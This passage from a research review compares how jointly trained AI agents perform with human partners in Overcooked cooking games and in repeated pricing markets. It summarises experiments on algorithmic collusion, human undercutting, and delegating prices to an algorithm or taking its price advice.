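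Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people recruited through Prolific. In a kitchen where cooks could make soup from either onions or tomatoes, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the best earlier method, which draws partners at random from the same kind of model. In Counter Circuit, a simpler kitchen, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both were close to the best possible score there. If so, Counter Circuit was too easy to show whether one method was better.

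All these agents played with people in the same kitchens they had trained in. Zhang and colleagues also vary the kitchens. Their method, CECP, first trains six self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with frozen copies of the six, again across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, and to do this well it has to anticipate its partner's next move.

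In the game with two goals, varying only the partners or only the goal positions during training was not enough. Agents trained on a single pair of goal positions failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. A self-play agent trained on many goal positions coped with new ones, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as CECP. Two agents whose choices of goal matched only by chance would also succeed about half the time, so this agent may have learned a convention much like the one in the example above.

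In Zhang and colleagues' human trial, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP's average score was significantly higher than every other agent's. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained specifically for the kitchen they played in.

Together these trials are good evidence that training methods can improve an agent's results with people. They are less useful for ranking the methods. In every trial the developers tested their own new method against rivals they had usually trained themselves, and the new method did best overall. CoMeDi beat an expert human partner in its developers' trial but lost to CECP in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

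The games were also very short. Those in Zhang and colleagues' study lasted 200 steps, about half a minute, and each participant played with each agent only once. If people need a few games to learn an agent's habits, such a trial favours agents that adapt quickly over agents that are easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues did, however, draw one of eight separately trained versions of each agent for each participant, so a single lucky training run couldn't decide the result.

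### When people prefer the predictable agent

In most of these trials, participants also gave their opinions of the agents, and these opinions usually matched the scores. Participants rated CoMeDi highest on every question. They found CECP more adaptable and less frustrating than its rivals, and said it got in their way less often.

On Coordination Ring in the COLE trial, participants rated MEP slightly above COLE for teamwork, contribution and clear intentions. Li and colleagues looked at recordings of the games and saw that MEP always went anticlockwise, so people could quickly plan their own route around it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts. The researchers conclude that participants mistook MEP's fixed route for good teamwork. As evidence, they point out that MEP did worse when a stand-in replaced the human.

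But the human teams in this kitchen also scored slightly more with MEP than with COLE. The participants' ratings agreed with these scores, and both disagreed with the automated test. The stand-in, a behaviour-cloning model from Carroll and colleagues' work, could not learn MEP's fixed route during a game, so the route hurt MEP's results with the stand-in but helped them with people. A tester who relied on the stand-in would have picked the wrong agent for this kitchen, although the difference was small.

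Li and colleagues' concern still has some merit. The person adapted to the MEP agent, and neither the team score nor the ratings measure how much effort that took. A fixed route is easy to work around when there are only two directions. Adapting would probably be harder in a larger task, or with several agents that each had a different fixed habit.

When the students compared their two agents at the end, they preferred COLE overall, even to MEP. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, COLE averaged 0.68 against MEP, 0.70 against a population agent like the one in the 2019 trial, 0.85 against fictitious co-play and 0.88 against the self-play agent. COLE's lead over fictitious co-play was larger than its lead over the population agent, which is surprising because fictitious co-play was designed to provide more varied partners. A different group of students made each comparison,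 so differences between the groups may explain this result.

### Are the agents following conventions or just lost?

Gessler and colleagues argue that most failures between separately trained agents in Overcooked occur because the agents end up in situations they never encountered in training and can't handle. They think conventions have little to do with these failures.

Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of several numbered lamps. Bob sees the lamp and has to name the animal. An odd-numbered lamp always means one animal and an even-numbered lamp the other, whichever button Alice presses, so the players have nothing to agree on. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents in self-play, and every pair did well. When the researchers swapped partners, many of the new pairs failed, because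 each Bob had learned only the lamps that his own Alice used. A Bob that had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner. In the game with goals A and B, by contrast, an agent that has seen every situation still has to guess which goal its partner prefers.

To find out which explanation fits Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each kitchen in ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting situations. They collected these situations by pairing different agents and saving every tenth step of their games. The second group practised from the saved situations, but only with copies of themselves, so two different agents had no chance to develop a shared convention. The table shows the average scores.

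| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varied starting states removed nearly all of the gap between an agent's score with its own copy and its score with other agents. In Counter Circuit, the gap fell from 104 points to 44. These results strongly support Gessler and colleagues' explanation.

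The case is weaker for Coordination Ring. The score with other agents doubled, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from a real conflict over direction. When Zhang and colleagues placed their self-play agents in the bottom left corner of this kitchen holding an onion, some went clockwise and others anticlockwise.

The two explanations also overlap. The saved situations probably include moments when two cooks block each other, and an agent that practises getting out of them becomes easier to work with, whatever its partner's convention.

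The human trials give some indirect support to Gessler and colleagues' view. Sarkar and colleagues identified which of CoMeDi's eight conventions each of their 25 participants followed most often. Twenty participants mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, yet the self-play agent scored lowest in the trial. If most people shared its convention, something other than mismatched conventions must explain its low score, and unfamiliar situations are a good candidate. The evidence is not conclusive because the analysis used games with the CoMeDi agent, which may have drawn people towards that convention.

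CECP's results are further evidence that an agent may not need very different training partners to work well with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method's training partners differed in their choice of actions. CECP's partners scored 0.30, about the same as those of fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below CoMeDi's (0.43), yet CECP did better with people. Training in many kitchens, which exposes an agent to many more situations, may have mattered more than partner differences. The prediction task could also explain part of the advantage. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a comparison of actions can miss real differences in strategy.

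Conventions do matter in other games. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version, cooks see only part of the kitchen and sometimes only one of them knows the recipe. In one layout, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it loses points. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents, because wrong dishes lose points. Training from varied starting situations raised the score with other agents only to −17, because experiencing more situations isn't enough for an agent to work out what a private signal means.

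All the scores in *OvercookedV2* come from games between agents, so they don't show how much of the gap with people has the same cause. Results from Cramped Room suggest that people cause problems that other agents don't. Separately trained agents lost almost nothing there when they changed partners, but a few plates in unusual places made the online agents useless. The online agents were older, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a tester who saw only the two-point gap in the table would have had no reason to expect that failure.

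A low team score in the earlier human trials shows that an agent fails with people, but not that people and agents have conflicting conventions. The human-aware agent in the 2019 trial may have done better because it had learned something about people, or because its somewhat random training partner led it into more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered the second explanation but thought it unlikely, partly because the population agent had also trained with several partners and still did badly. But that population had only three agents, so the population agent may not have seen many more situations than the self-play agent did.

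A tester could separate the two causes by restarting the game from the point where a person and an agent got stuck, this time with two copies of the agent playing. If the copies also get stuck, the agent probably can't handle the situation and needs more training on similar ones. If they carry on cooking, a conflict with the person's way of playing is the more likely cause. The check needs no additional participants, as long as the tester has recorded the full state of the kitchen at every step.

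## Pricing algorithms that compete with people

A team in Overcooked loses points when its members can't work together, but buyers in a market benefit when sellers can't, because the sellers undercut each other. An agent that colludes with its training partners is therefore more dangerous if it can also collude with people. The fullest evidence comes from Werner, who tested every mix of people and agents in markets with two and three sellers.

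The rules are as described earlier, with 60 buyers who pay at most 4, prices from 0 to 5 and a 95% chance of another round. With three sellers, each earns 80 if all charge 4 and 20 if all charge 1. A single seller who undercuts to 3 still earns 180, so undercutting is more tempting than with two sellers.

### How the agent learned its prices

Werner adopted a training method from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, where agents consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. Each entry Q in the agent's table estimates its total future profit from charging a given price in a given state, meaning after a given set of prices in the previous round. When a round is over, the agent updates the entry it has just used, with 0.95 as the weight on later profits:

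new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the new state)

The learning rate α determines how far one round can move the estimate. Suppose both sellers charge 4 in two consecutive rounds, and the agent's entry for charging 4 after the first of them is 2,000, the highest in that state. The agent earns 120, so the part in brackets is 120 + 0.95 × 2,000 = 2,020. With α = 0.027, the value used for the two-seller agent in the experiment, the entry rises to about 2,000.5. If both sellers kept charging 4 forever, it would eventually reach 2,400.

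An agent can't learn the value of a price it never tries, so during training it sometimes picks a price at random. The probability of a random pick starts at 1 and falls as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds so far. For the two-seller agent, β was about 0.00000001, so the probability took about 69 million rounds to fall to one half. Training ended when the best price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

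Different training runs produce different strategies, and Werner needed a single one for participants to play against. He took the position of a firm that wants an agent to be profitable, hard to exploit and able to recover from a price war, and scored the agents accordingly:

Ψ = Γ × average of V over all states

V is the future profit that the agent expects from a given state. Γ is the share of states in which the agent's price is the best reply to its training partners' final strategies. An agent's score is its average V multiplied by its Γ, so an agent with an average V of 2,000 and a Γ of 0.9 scores 1,800, while one with 2,200 and 0.7 scores 1,540. Because the average covers all states, an agent scores poorly if it earns a lot while everyone charges 4 but never returns to that state after a disturbance. For each market size, Werner chose the highest-scoring agent from the simulation.

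Participants therefore faced an unusually successful agent. Across all the two-seller simulations, only about 5% of agents learned exactly this win-stay lose-shift rule, and another 29% learned a version with different high and low prices. But all of the 100 best agents had learned it, so a firm that selected its agent in a similar way would probably end up with an agent that used the same rule. Of the 100 best three-seller agents, 26% used the chosen rule and 53% used longer punishments, most of which appeared only once. The three-seller results therefore depend much more on which agent Werner chose.

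### Average prices in the seven kinds of market

Werner ran the sessions online in May and June 2021 with 313 people, each of whom took part in only one kind of market. The table shows average prices over all three supergames.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 person, 1 agent | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 agents | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
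| 2 people, 1 agent | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| 1 person, 2 agents | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 3 agents | 2.26 | 0.42 |

Werner compared the markets with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether prices in one kind of market tend to rank higher than in another. With two sellers, replacing one person with an agent made no detectable difference (p = 0.84), but prices were significantly higher when both sellers were agents (p < 0.01). With three sellers, replacing one person with an agent lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32 (p = 0.07), and replacing a second raised it to 2.48 (p < 0.01). Prices did not differ significantly between markets with two agents and those with three (p = 0.76).

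The drop to 1.32 is suggestive at best, because it is not significant at the 5% level and comes from only seven matching groups of each kind. It still counts against the registered hypothesis that the first agent would raise the price.

People also learned to charge more with experience, which their averages don't show. In markets with three people, the price rose from 1.57 in the first supergame to 1.95 in the second and 2.40 in the third. The overall average of 1.86 gives the most weight to beginners because the first supergame was the longest. Three agents charged significantly more than three people in the first two supergames, but not in the third (p = 0.98). In markets with two sellers, agents charged more than people throughout. Extra sessions with six supergames led to the same conclusions.

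Adding a third seller lowered the price by about 1.7 in agents-only markets and by about 0.4 between experienced people. The agents' strategies were also less robust with three sellers, making undercutting unprofitable in 62.7% of simulations, compared with 81.4% with two. A high average price alone doesn't show that undercutting is unprofitable, because learning algorithms in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) sometimes reached high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

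The figure for three agents is an average over 1,000 training runs with the same settings, and only about 1% of those runs produced the exact strategy that the participants faced. Three agents using that strategy would settle on a price of 4 within a few rounds and stay there, because each charges 4 as long as the others do. Their collusion index would be 1, compared with 0.49 when one seller is a person and 0.11 when two are. When the agents' strategy is held fixed, people therefore make a large difference in three-seller markets too, even though comparing 2.48 with 2.26 suggests that the last human seller hardly matters.

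### What happens after a person undercuts

Under win-stay lose-shift, the agent responds to undercutting by charging 1 and returns to 4 only once every seller has charged 1. The table shows two people who each undercut a single agent in round 2. One matches the agent's low price in the next round, and the other tries to make amends by going straight back to 4.

| Round | Prices if the person matches (person, agent) | Person's profit | Prices if the person makes amends (person, agent) | Person's profit |
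|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 120 | 4, 4 | 120 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 180 | 3, 4 | 180 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 30 | 4, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 120 | 4, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 4 | 120 | 1, 1 | 30 |
| 6 | 4, 4 | 120 | 4, 4 | 120 |
| Total | | 690 | | 450 |

Someone who never undercut would have earned 720, so the first person loses 30 by undercutting and the second loses 270. The second person sells nothing while they keep their price at 4, because prices of 4 and 1 don't end the punishment. To end it, they have to charge 1 themselves, which a human rival would probably see as continuing the price war.

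Against two agents, undercutting is profitable. A person who charges 3 whenever the agents return to 4, and 1 otherwise, earns 180 + 20 = 200 every two rounds, compared with 160 for staying at 4. Werner's score was meant to favour agents that are hard to exploit, but it only penalises exploitable agents and doesn't rule them out.

Werner estimated participants' strategies by fitting a statistical model to their prices in the last supergame. The model assumes that each person follows one of four strategies and sometimes makes an error. Profits in the table are for two rounds.

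| Person's strategy | Profit against 1 agent | Share of people | Profit against 2 agents | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 240 | 61% | 160 | 48% |
| Undercut to 3 whenever the agent returns to 4 | 210 | 29% | 200 | 29% |
| Undercut to 2 whenever the agent returns to 4 | 150 | 0% | 140 | 2% |
| Always charge 1 | 90 | 10% | 80 | 22% |

If everyone had used the most profitable strategy, the price would have been 4 against one agent. Against two agents, it would have alternated between 3 and 1, for an average of 2. The actual averages over the whole session were 2.61 and 2.48, because people's mistakes lowered the price in the first market and raised it in the second. A tester who had replaced the participants with perfectly rational sellers would have overestimated the first price and underestimated the second. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang likewise criticise evaluations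 of collusion for relying on assumptions about how rational the other side is.

Werner attributes the results of the mixed markets to this variety of human strategies. A market with one person and one agent has about the same average price as a market with two people, but individual markets usually end up well above or below that average. Werner argues that in markets with two people and one agent, the people have to change their behaviour together. The agent returns to a price of 4 only after all three sellers have charged 1, and it stays there only if both people charge 4 in the next round. Some groups managed this, but most stayed at 1.

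The agent's reaction to amends may partly explain why so few groups managed it. Suppose all three sellers are charging 1 in a price war, and one person charges 4 to propose a truce. The prices are then no longer all 1, so the agent charges 1 for another round. Raising the price is the obvious way to propose a truce, but it prolongs the price war, and the other person sees the proposal fail.

Werner's estimates can neither confirm nor rule this out. None of the four strategies includes making amends, so the model would count such attempts as errors. Errors made up about 8% of prices against one agent and 16% against two, and the model was not fitted to markets with two people. The estimates also cover only the last supergame, by which time many people would have learned that returning immediately to a price of 4 doesn't work. Prices from the first supergame would be better evidence.

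An additional experiment suggests that people struggle to cooperate with agents whose behavior they can't understand. Werner paired single participants with two high-scoring agents that had learned longer and more complicated punishments. Participants couldn't profitably exploit these agents, and their best reply was to keep their price at 4. In theory, prices should therefore have been higher than with win-stay lose-shift, but they were lower in every supergame. In Overcooked, people also did slightly better in one kitchen with an agent that always took the same route. In both settings, simple behavior made the agent easier to cooperate with, but in the market this cooperation raises prices for buyers.

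### A tit-for-tat agent that raised prices

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite effect when one of three sellers was an agent. In their experiment, with 309 participants in Düsseldorf and Bonn, sellers chose between two prices. Each seller earned 800 if all three chose the high price and 480 if all three chose the low price. A single seller who undercut the other two earned 1,440.

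The researchers chose the agent's strategy themselves, using a version of tit-for-tat, in which a player copies what the other side did last. The agent starts with the high price. After that, its probability of choosing the high price equals the share of its rivals who chose it in the previous round. If one of the two people did, the probability is 50%.

When participants didn't know whether an agent was present, sellers in markets with one chose the high price 51% of the time by the third supergame, compared with 22% in markets with only people. Among participants who knew, the figures were 38% and 28%. These figures leave out the first and last few rounds and include the agent's own choices, but excluding those choices doesn't change the order. When Normann and Sternberg combined both conditions, the agent's effect was significant from the second supergame on, but it was not significant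 among participants who knew whether an agent was present.

Werner's participants always knew which sellers were agents, so the second comparison is the closer match to Werner's experiment. It shows an increase that could be due to chance, while Werner found a decrease that just missed statistical significance. The results of the two experiments differ less than the headline findings suggest, though the difference in direction still needs an explanation.

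The incentives were probably not the cause, because they were similar in the two markets. If all three sellers respond to any undercutting by charging the low price forever, collusion is stable in Normann and Sternberg's market when the chance of another round is at least 67%, and in Werner's when it is at least 63%.

Normann and Sternberg argue that the agent helps because it is committed to its strategy, so people face one less unpredictable rival. Its forgiveness slightly weakens this effect, because a seller who undercuts still has some chance of a high price from the agent in the next round, which raises the 67% threshold to 69%. Normann and Sternberg expected the gain in predictability to matter more. Werner used the same argument to predict higher prices in mixed markets, but prices did not rise even though his agent was just as committed, so commitment alone is evidently not enough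 to raise them.

A more likely explanation is how the agents respond when a person tries to cooperate. When one person returns to the high price during a price war, the tit-for-tat agent follows half of the time, so that two of the three sellers are cooperating, while Werner's agent never follows. People rarely make up for this. In Normann and Sternberg's experiment, a person who had undercut two cooperating rivals returned to the high price only 29% of the time, whereas the tit-for-tat agent would always have done so.

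Tit-for-tat is also more familiar to people than win-stay lose-shift. According to Normann and Sternberg, studies of the two-player prisoner's dilemma find that most people's behaviour fits tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation or constant defection. The meaning of cooperation is obvious when the price grid has only two prices, but with six, someone may charge 3 as a compromise and find that the agent treats it as undercutting.

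Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) also found evidence that strategy matters. When people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma online against learning algorithms, some built to imitate people and others to maximise profit, their cooperation depended on both the type of opponent and its strategy.

All sellers earned more on average in markets with a tit-for-tat agent, but the firm that used the agent earned significantly less than its rivals, so each firm would prefer a rival to adopt it first. In both experiments, the researchers decided which firms used an agent. A later section covers work by Normann and colleagues, who let participants make that choice.

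### An agent that rewards small steps

The 2018 experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* shows that an agent can also be designed to draw people into collusion. Each of 40 students played 600 rounds against the same program. In each round, both sides chose how much to produce at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price was 120 divided by the total quantity. Each also received a fixed 10. If both produced 3, the competitive quantity, the price was 20 and each earned 40. If both produced the minimum of 0.1, the price was 600 and each earned 69.

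The researchers wrote the agent's rule by hand:

agent's profit − 40 = 1.296 × (person's profit − 40)

In every round, the agent chooses the quantity that would make this equation true if the person repeated their last choice. People can therefore raise their own profit above 40 only by raising the agent's even more, which is why the researchers call the strategy extortion. They set the multiple at 1.296 because with a larger one, a person could earn more by alternating between small and large quantities.

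Under this rule, a person who settles on a quantity of 3 earns 40 per round. At 2 they earn about 48, at 1 about 57 and at 0.1 about 65. Someone who cuts production from 3 to 2 loses 2 in that round, then earns about 8 more per round than before the cut. A person can therefore find the collusive outcome by making small changes and keeping the ones that raise their earnings, without understanding the agent's rule. A person facing Werner's agent gets no such feedback, because while the agent charges 1, they earn nothing whether they charge 2, 3 or 4.

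The students' median quantity fell from 2.01 in the first 50 rounds to 0.10 in the last 200, when the median profits were 64.81 for the students and 70.30 for the agent. The researchers conclude that people fully collude with the agent, but not everyone did. In the second half of the experiment, the students' average quantity was 0.92 and their median was 0.27, so some were still producing a lot.

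It is also unclear how much collusion the agent added. The comparison with two human sellers comes from an earlier study by other researchers, which used the same market but ran for 1,200 rounds. Late in that study, the median seller earned 68.53, so two people earned about as much as a person and the agent did. The agent seems to have sped up collusion without making it more profitable. Even the difference in speed could have other causes, because the two experiments took place separately.

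The table compares the three designs.

| | Werner | Normann and Sternberg | *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Choices | 6 prices | 2 prices | quantities from 0.1 to 6 |
| Source of the agent's rule | self-play | chosen by researchers | written by researchers |
| Rounds per person | 53 | 65 | 600 |
| Agent's reply when one person cooperates during a price war | stays at 1 | high price half of the time | smaller quantity |
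| One agent's effect compared with people only | none with 2 sellers, perhaps lower prices with 3 | higher prices | faster collusion |

The two agents that promoted collusion were built to cooperate or to make people cooperate. The third agent, which learned from other agents, did not promote collusion. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, but self-play gives an agent no reason to reward the kinds of gestures people make, because its training partners don't need them.

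### How few human sellers undo high prices

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies the same question with a mathematical model. N sellers with no costs set prices between 0 and 1 and compete in each round for a single sale, which goes to the seller with the lowest price. At first all sellers use AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. Then one seller stops using its agent and sets prices by hand.

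The model assumes that this person plays a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that over a long series of rounds they earn on average at least as much as any one fixed price would have earned against the prices their rivals actually charged. (The earlier sections use "regret" differently.) The assumption is meant to cover simple behaviour, such as mostly charging whatever price has worked best so far.

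It is enough to limit how high prices can stay. The argument is simplest when the person takes over from the seller with the lowest profit:

1. The sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the one with the lowest profit earns at most 1/N.
2. Since the agents were in equilibrium, the person who replaces that seller can't earn more than about 1/N either.
3. A fixed price p would have won every round in which all rivals charged more than p. The person earned at least as much as that price would have, so all rivals can have charged more than p in at most a share 1/(Np) of rounds.
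4. Adding this up over all values of p gives a limit on the average market price:

average price ≤ (1 + ln N) / N

The limit is about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.70 with three, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues show that a limit of the same order applies when the person replaces any seller whose profit is at or below the median. They also construct agents that keep the price at the level in the formula, so proving a lower limit would require further assumptions. But if the person replaces the most profitable seller, the price can stay close to 1 in a market of any size.

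With M human sellers, the limit is M/e^(M−1), regardless of which sellers they replace or what the agents do. This is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. A handful of people is therefore enough to bring prices close to the competitive level, but one or two may not be.

Werner's results fall within these limits, but this is weak support for the theory because the limits for markets with two or three sellers would allow almost any result. The collusion index was 0.54 with one person and one agent, 0.49 with one person and two agents, and 0.11 with two people and one agent. The limits also apply strictly only to long games with finely spaced prices, while Werner's sellers had six prices and played at most 25 rounds with the same rivals.

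The assumption that people are no-regret players fits the experiments badly. In Werner's two-seller market, someone who always charges 4 earns 120 per round. Against the agent's actual prices, a fixed price of 3 would have earned 180, so this person has a regret of 60 in every round and doesn't satisfy the assumption. Yet an estimated 61% of participants played this way in the last supergame, and this was the right choice because the agent would have punished a price of 3. Regret as defined here ignores such reactions because it takes the rivals' prices as given. Only 29% of participants undercut the agent every time it returned to 4. They do satisfy the assumption, because they earned 210 every two rounds and no fixed price would have earned more than 180 in that time.

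The students who colluded in the 2018 experiment would fail the same test. Someone who produced 0.1 while the agent produced 0.11 earned about 66, but could have earned about 108 by producing around 1 if the agent hadn't reacted. The model therefore leaves out people who learn that cooperation is more profitable, who are the most likely to keep prices high.

Collina and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for the laboratory findings. They describe Werner's study and Normann and Sternberg's study as both showing that prices rise as more sellers adopt agents. This oversimplifies Werner's findings, since the first agent in a three-seller market seems to have lowered the price. Collina and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment by Schauer and Schnurr, in which coordination problems made prices lower in mixed markets than in all-human ones. That result fits Werner's figure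 of 1.32 much better than the summary does.

Normann and Sternberg concluded almost the opposite from their own experiment, that regulators can't rely on human sellers to restrain collusive algorithms. The two claims are compatible because Collina and colleagues replace agents with people in a market where sellers already collude, while Normann and Sternberg add an agent to a market of people. For three sellers, the theory even supports Normann and Sternberg's more pessimistic view, because its limits still allow high prices.

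These limits assume that the agents keep the strategies they had before the person arrived, except for the limit for several people, which allows any strategies. In an extension, Collina and colleagues let the agents form a new equilibrium once they know which seller is a person and how that person plays. The price can then stay close to 1 no matter how many agents there are. An experiment with agents whose strategies are fixed can't test this case, which may become more relevant as firms turn to language-model agents that can adjust to a rival during play.

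## People who can adopt, follow or override a pricing algorithm

In the market experiments described so far, the researchers decided which sellers used an algorithm. Real firms decide this themselves, along with how much control to keep. Normann and colleagues mention a large online retailer whose algorithms set prices unless staff step in, and hotel software that only recommends prices to a manager.

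These decisions matter because an algorithm that colludes with its own copy can do so only if a rival uses it too. In the study of German petrol stations, margins stayed close to human-pricing levels where only one of two competing stations had adopted an algorithm. An experiment that assigns the algorithm to sellers can't show that collusion could fail because a rival doesn't adopt it. It can also miss collusion that starts when the software's supplier steers competing sellers towards the same strategy.

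### Delegating or taking advice

Normann and colleagues recruited 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, 100 for each of three conditions. They used Werner's two-seller market and his frozen win-stay lose-shift agent, which charges 1 after undercutting and returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. Everyone played five supergames. In the first condition, people set every price themselves. In the second, each seller chose at the start of a supergame whether to delegate all pricing to the algorithm until the supergame ended. In the third, sellers chose whether to receive the algorithm's price as a recommendation. The recommended price was already filled in on their screen, and they could override it in any round.

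Everyone practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds. Participants who could use it also saw the average profits from Werner's experiment. In that experiment, sellers earned about 2,120 each when both had the algorithm and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one seller had it, that seller earned 1,190 and the rival 1,577. Based on these figures, adopting the algorithm gives a seller the higher expected profit if there is at least an 18% chance that the rival will adopt it too.

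Between 45% and 86% of sellers adopted the algorithm, depending on the condition and the supergame. The table shows how adoption and prices changed. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices, which is what buyers pay.

| | No algorithm | Delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, first supergame | – | 70% | 86% |
| Adoption, last supergame | – | 47% | 77% |
| Market price, first supergame | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
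| Market price, last supergame | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

An agents-only run with this algorithm would have produced a price of 4 throughout. When people decided whether to adopt it, delegation raised prices only at first. By the last supergame, the price without any algorithm was 0.40 higher than with delegation and 0.90 higher than with recommendations.

The evidence for the 0.90 gap is strong. The 0.40 gap is significant in Normann and colleagues' regression (p < 0.05), but not in a rank test comparing the ten matching groups in each condition (p = 0.11). Over the whole session, delegation had no significant effect on prices. It is therefore safer to conclude that delegation did not raise prices among experienced sellers than that it lowered them.

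If 47% of sellers adopt the agent and meet at random, the two-seller markets in Werner's composition grid imply an average price of about 2.87, which is 0.39 above the all-human price. The actual difference in the last supergame was about as large but in the other direction. The calculation is rough because Werner's averages include beginners, but it suggests that testers can't predict the effect of voluntary adoption just by measuring prices in each assigned mix of sellers and weighting them by the adoption rate.

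### How access to a collusive algorithm led to lower prices

After the first supergame, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of the markets in the delegation condition, and exactly one did in about half. With recommendations, both sellers used the algorithm in 62% to 72% of markets. The next table shows average profits per round over all five supergames. Dividing the two sellers' combined profit by the 60 buyers gives the average price.

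| Sellers using the algorithm | Profits with delegation | Price | Profits with recommendations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 each | 4.0 | 69 each | 2.3 |
| One | 57 for the user, 95 for the rival | 2.5 | 61 each | 2.0 |
| Neither | 50 each | 1.7 | 70 each (few markets) | 2.3 |

In the delegation condition, 127 markets had one delegating seller. In 44 of them, the other seller undercut the algorithm each time it returned to 4, as some of Werner's participants had done. Undercutting this way earns a seller slightly less than cooperating, but leaves the rival with an average of only 15 per round. Only 27% of the sellers facing an algorithm cooperated throughout.

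Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to outperform the rival, since participants had practised against the algorithm and knew that cooperation paid better. But some of the undercutting may have been a mistake. In an experiment they cite, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2023) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot with a known strategy. Participants had nobody to outperform, yet most still defected too often.

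Sellers who had delegated and were then undercut had a reason to take back control. In the first supergame, 59% of the sellers who delegated and faced a human rival earned less than the average seller in a market where nobody had delegated. Delegating earned more on average whatever the rival did (120 compared with 95, and 57 compared with 50), but each seller saw only their own results.

Undercutting directly explains little of the price gap, although it gets most of the attention in Normann and colleagues' conclusion. In the last supergame, average prices inferred from profits were 2.9 where one seller had delegated and 1.4 where neither had. Markets with one delegating seller had prices only about 0.2 below those in the no-algorithm condition and made up half of the total, so they lowered the average by about 0.1. Markets where neither seller had delegated lowered it by almost 0.5, and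 fully delegated markets raised it by about 0.2.

The largest drop came from markets in which two people set prices by hand, as in the no-algorithm condition. Normann and colleagues suggest that sellers who decline the algorithm may be more competitive to begin with. They also observed that these sellers often started by testing whether the rival was an algorithm, which can spoil cooperation. They add that earlier price cycles may have made people wary. If the first explanation is right, the option to delegate changed these sellers' behaviour less than it appears from the figures, because the no-algorithm condition must also contain equally competitive pairs, whose results are averaged with those of less competitive pairs.

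With recommendations, prices fell for another reason. A typical price war could go like this:

1. The algorithm recommends 4 to both sellers. One follows, and the other overrides it and charges 3.
2. The algorithm recommends 1 to both. One follows, and the other charges 4, perhaps to make peace.
3. Since the sellers did not both charge 1, the algorithm recommends 1 again.
4. When both finally charge 1, the algorithm recommends 4, but one of them undercuts again.

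Most people followed a recommendation of 1, but between 32% and 43%, depending on the supergame, charged more. If everyone had followed the recommendations, each price war would have lasted one round. Price wars lasted 1.7 rounds on average when both sellers received recommendations and 3.1 when only one did. After the first price war in a market, sellers followed the recommendation to return to 4 in 37% of cases. Those who overrode a recommendation of 4 charged about 1.8 on average.

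People may prolong price wars with this algorithm by raising their price too early. Werner's data could not confirm this explanation, but these overrides are better evidence for it. In the no-algorithm condition, people gradually learned to reach a price of 4 together and keep it there. Recommendations seem to have disrupted that learning.

In psychology, algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than they do. In earlier forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people used an algorithm more if they could adjust its output, but their adjustments made the forecasts worse. Normann and colleagues see the same pattern in their market, where more sellers adopted the algorithm when they could override it but then rejected much of its advice.

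The adoption rates are weak evidence of trust, however. People lose nothing by asking for a recommendation, and they may learn what a rival with the same algorithm will do. People also undercut each other without any algorithm, so undercutting a recommended price may not show distrust of the algorithm. Attributing the same recommendations to a human adviser would show whether people object to the algorithm or to the advice.

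The sellers failed to coordinate. Two people who both received recommendations earned 69 each per round when they could have earned 120. This benefited the buyers, because a price lower by 0.90 saves the 60 of them a total of 54 per round. A software company would consider the recommendation tool a failure, but a competition authority would welcome the result.

### When every seller receives the same recommendation

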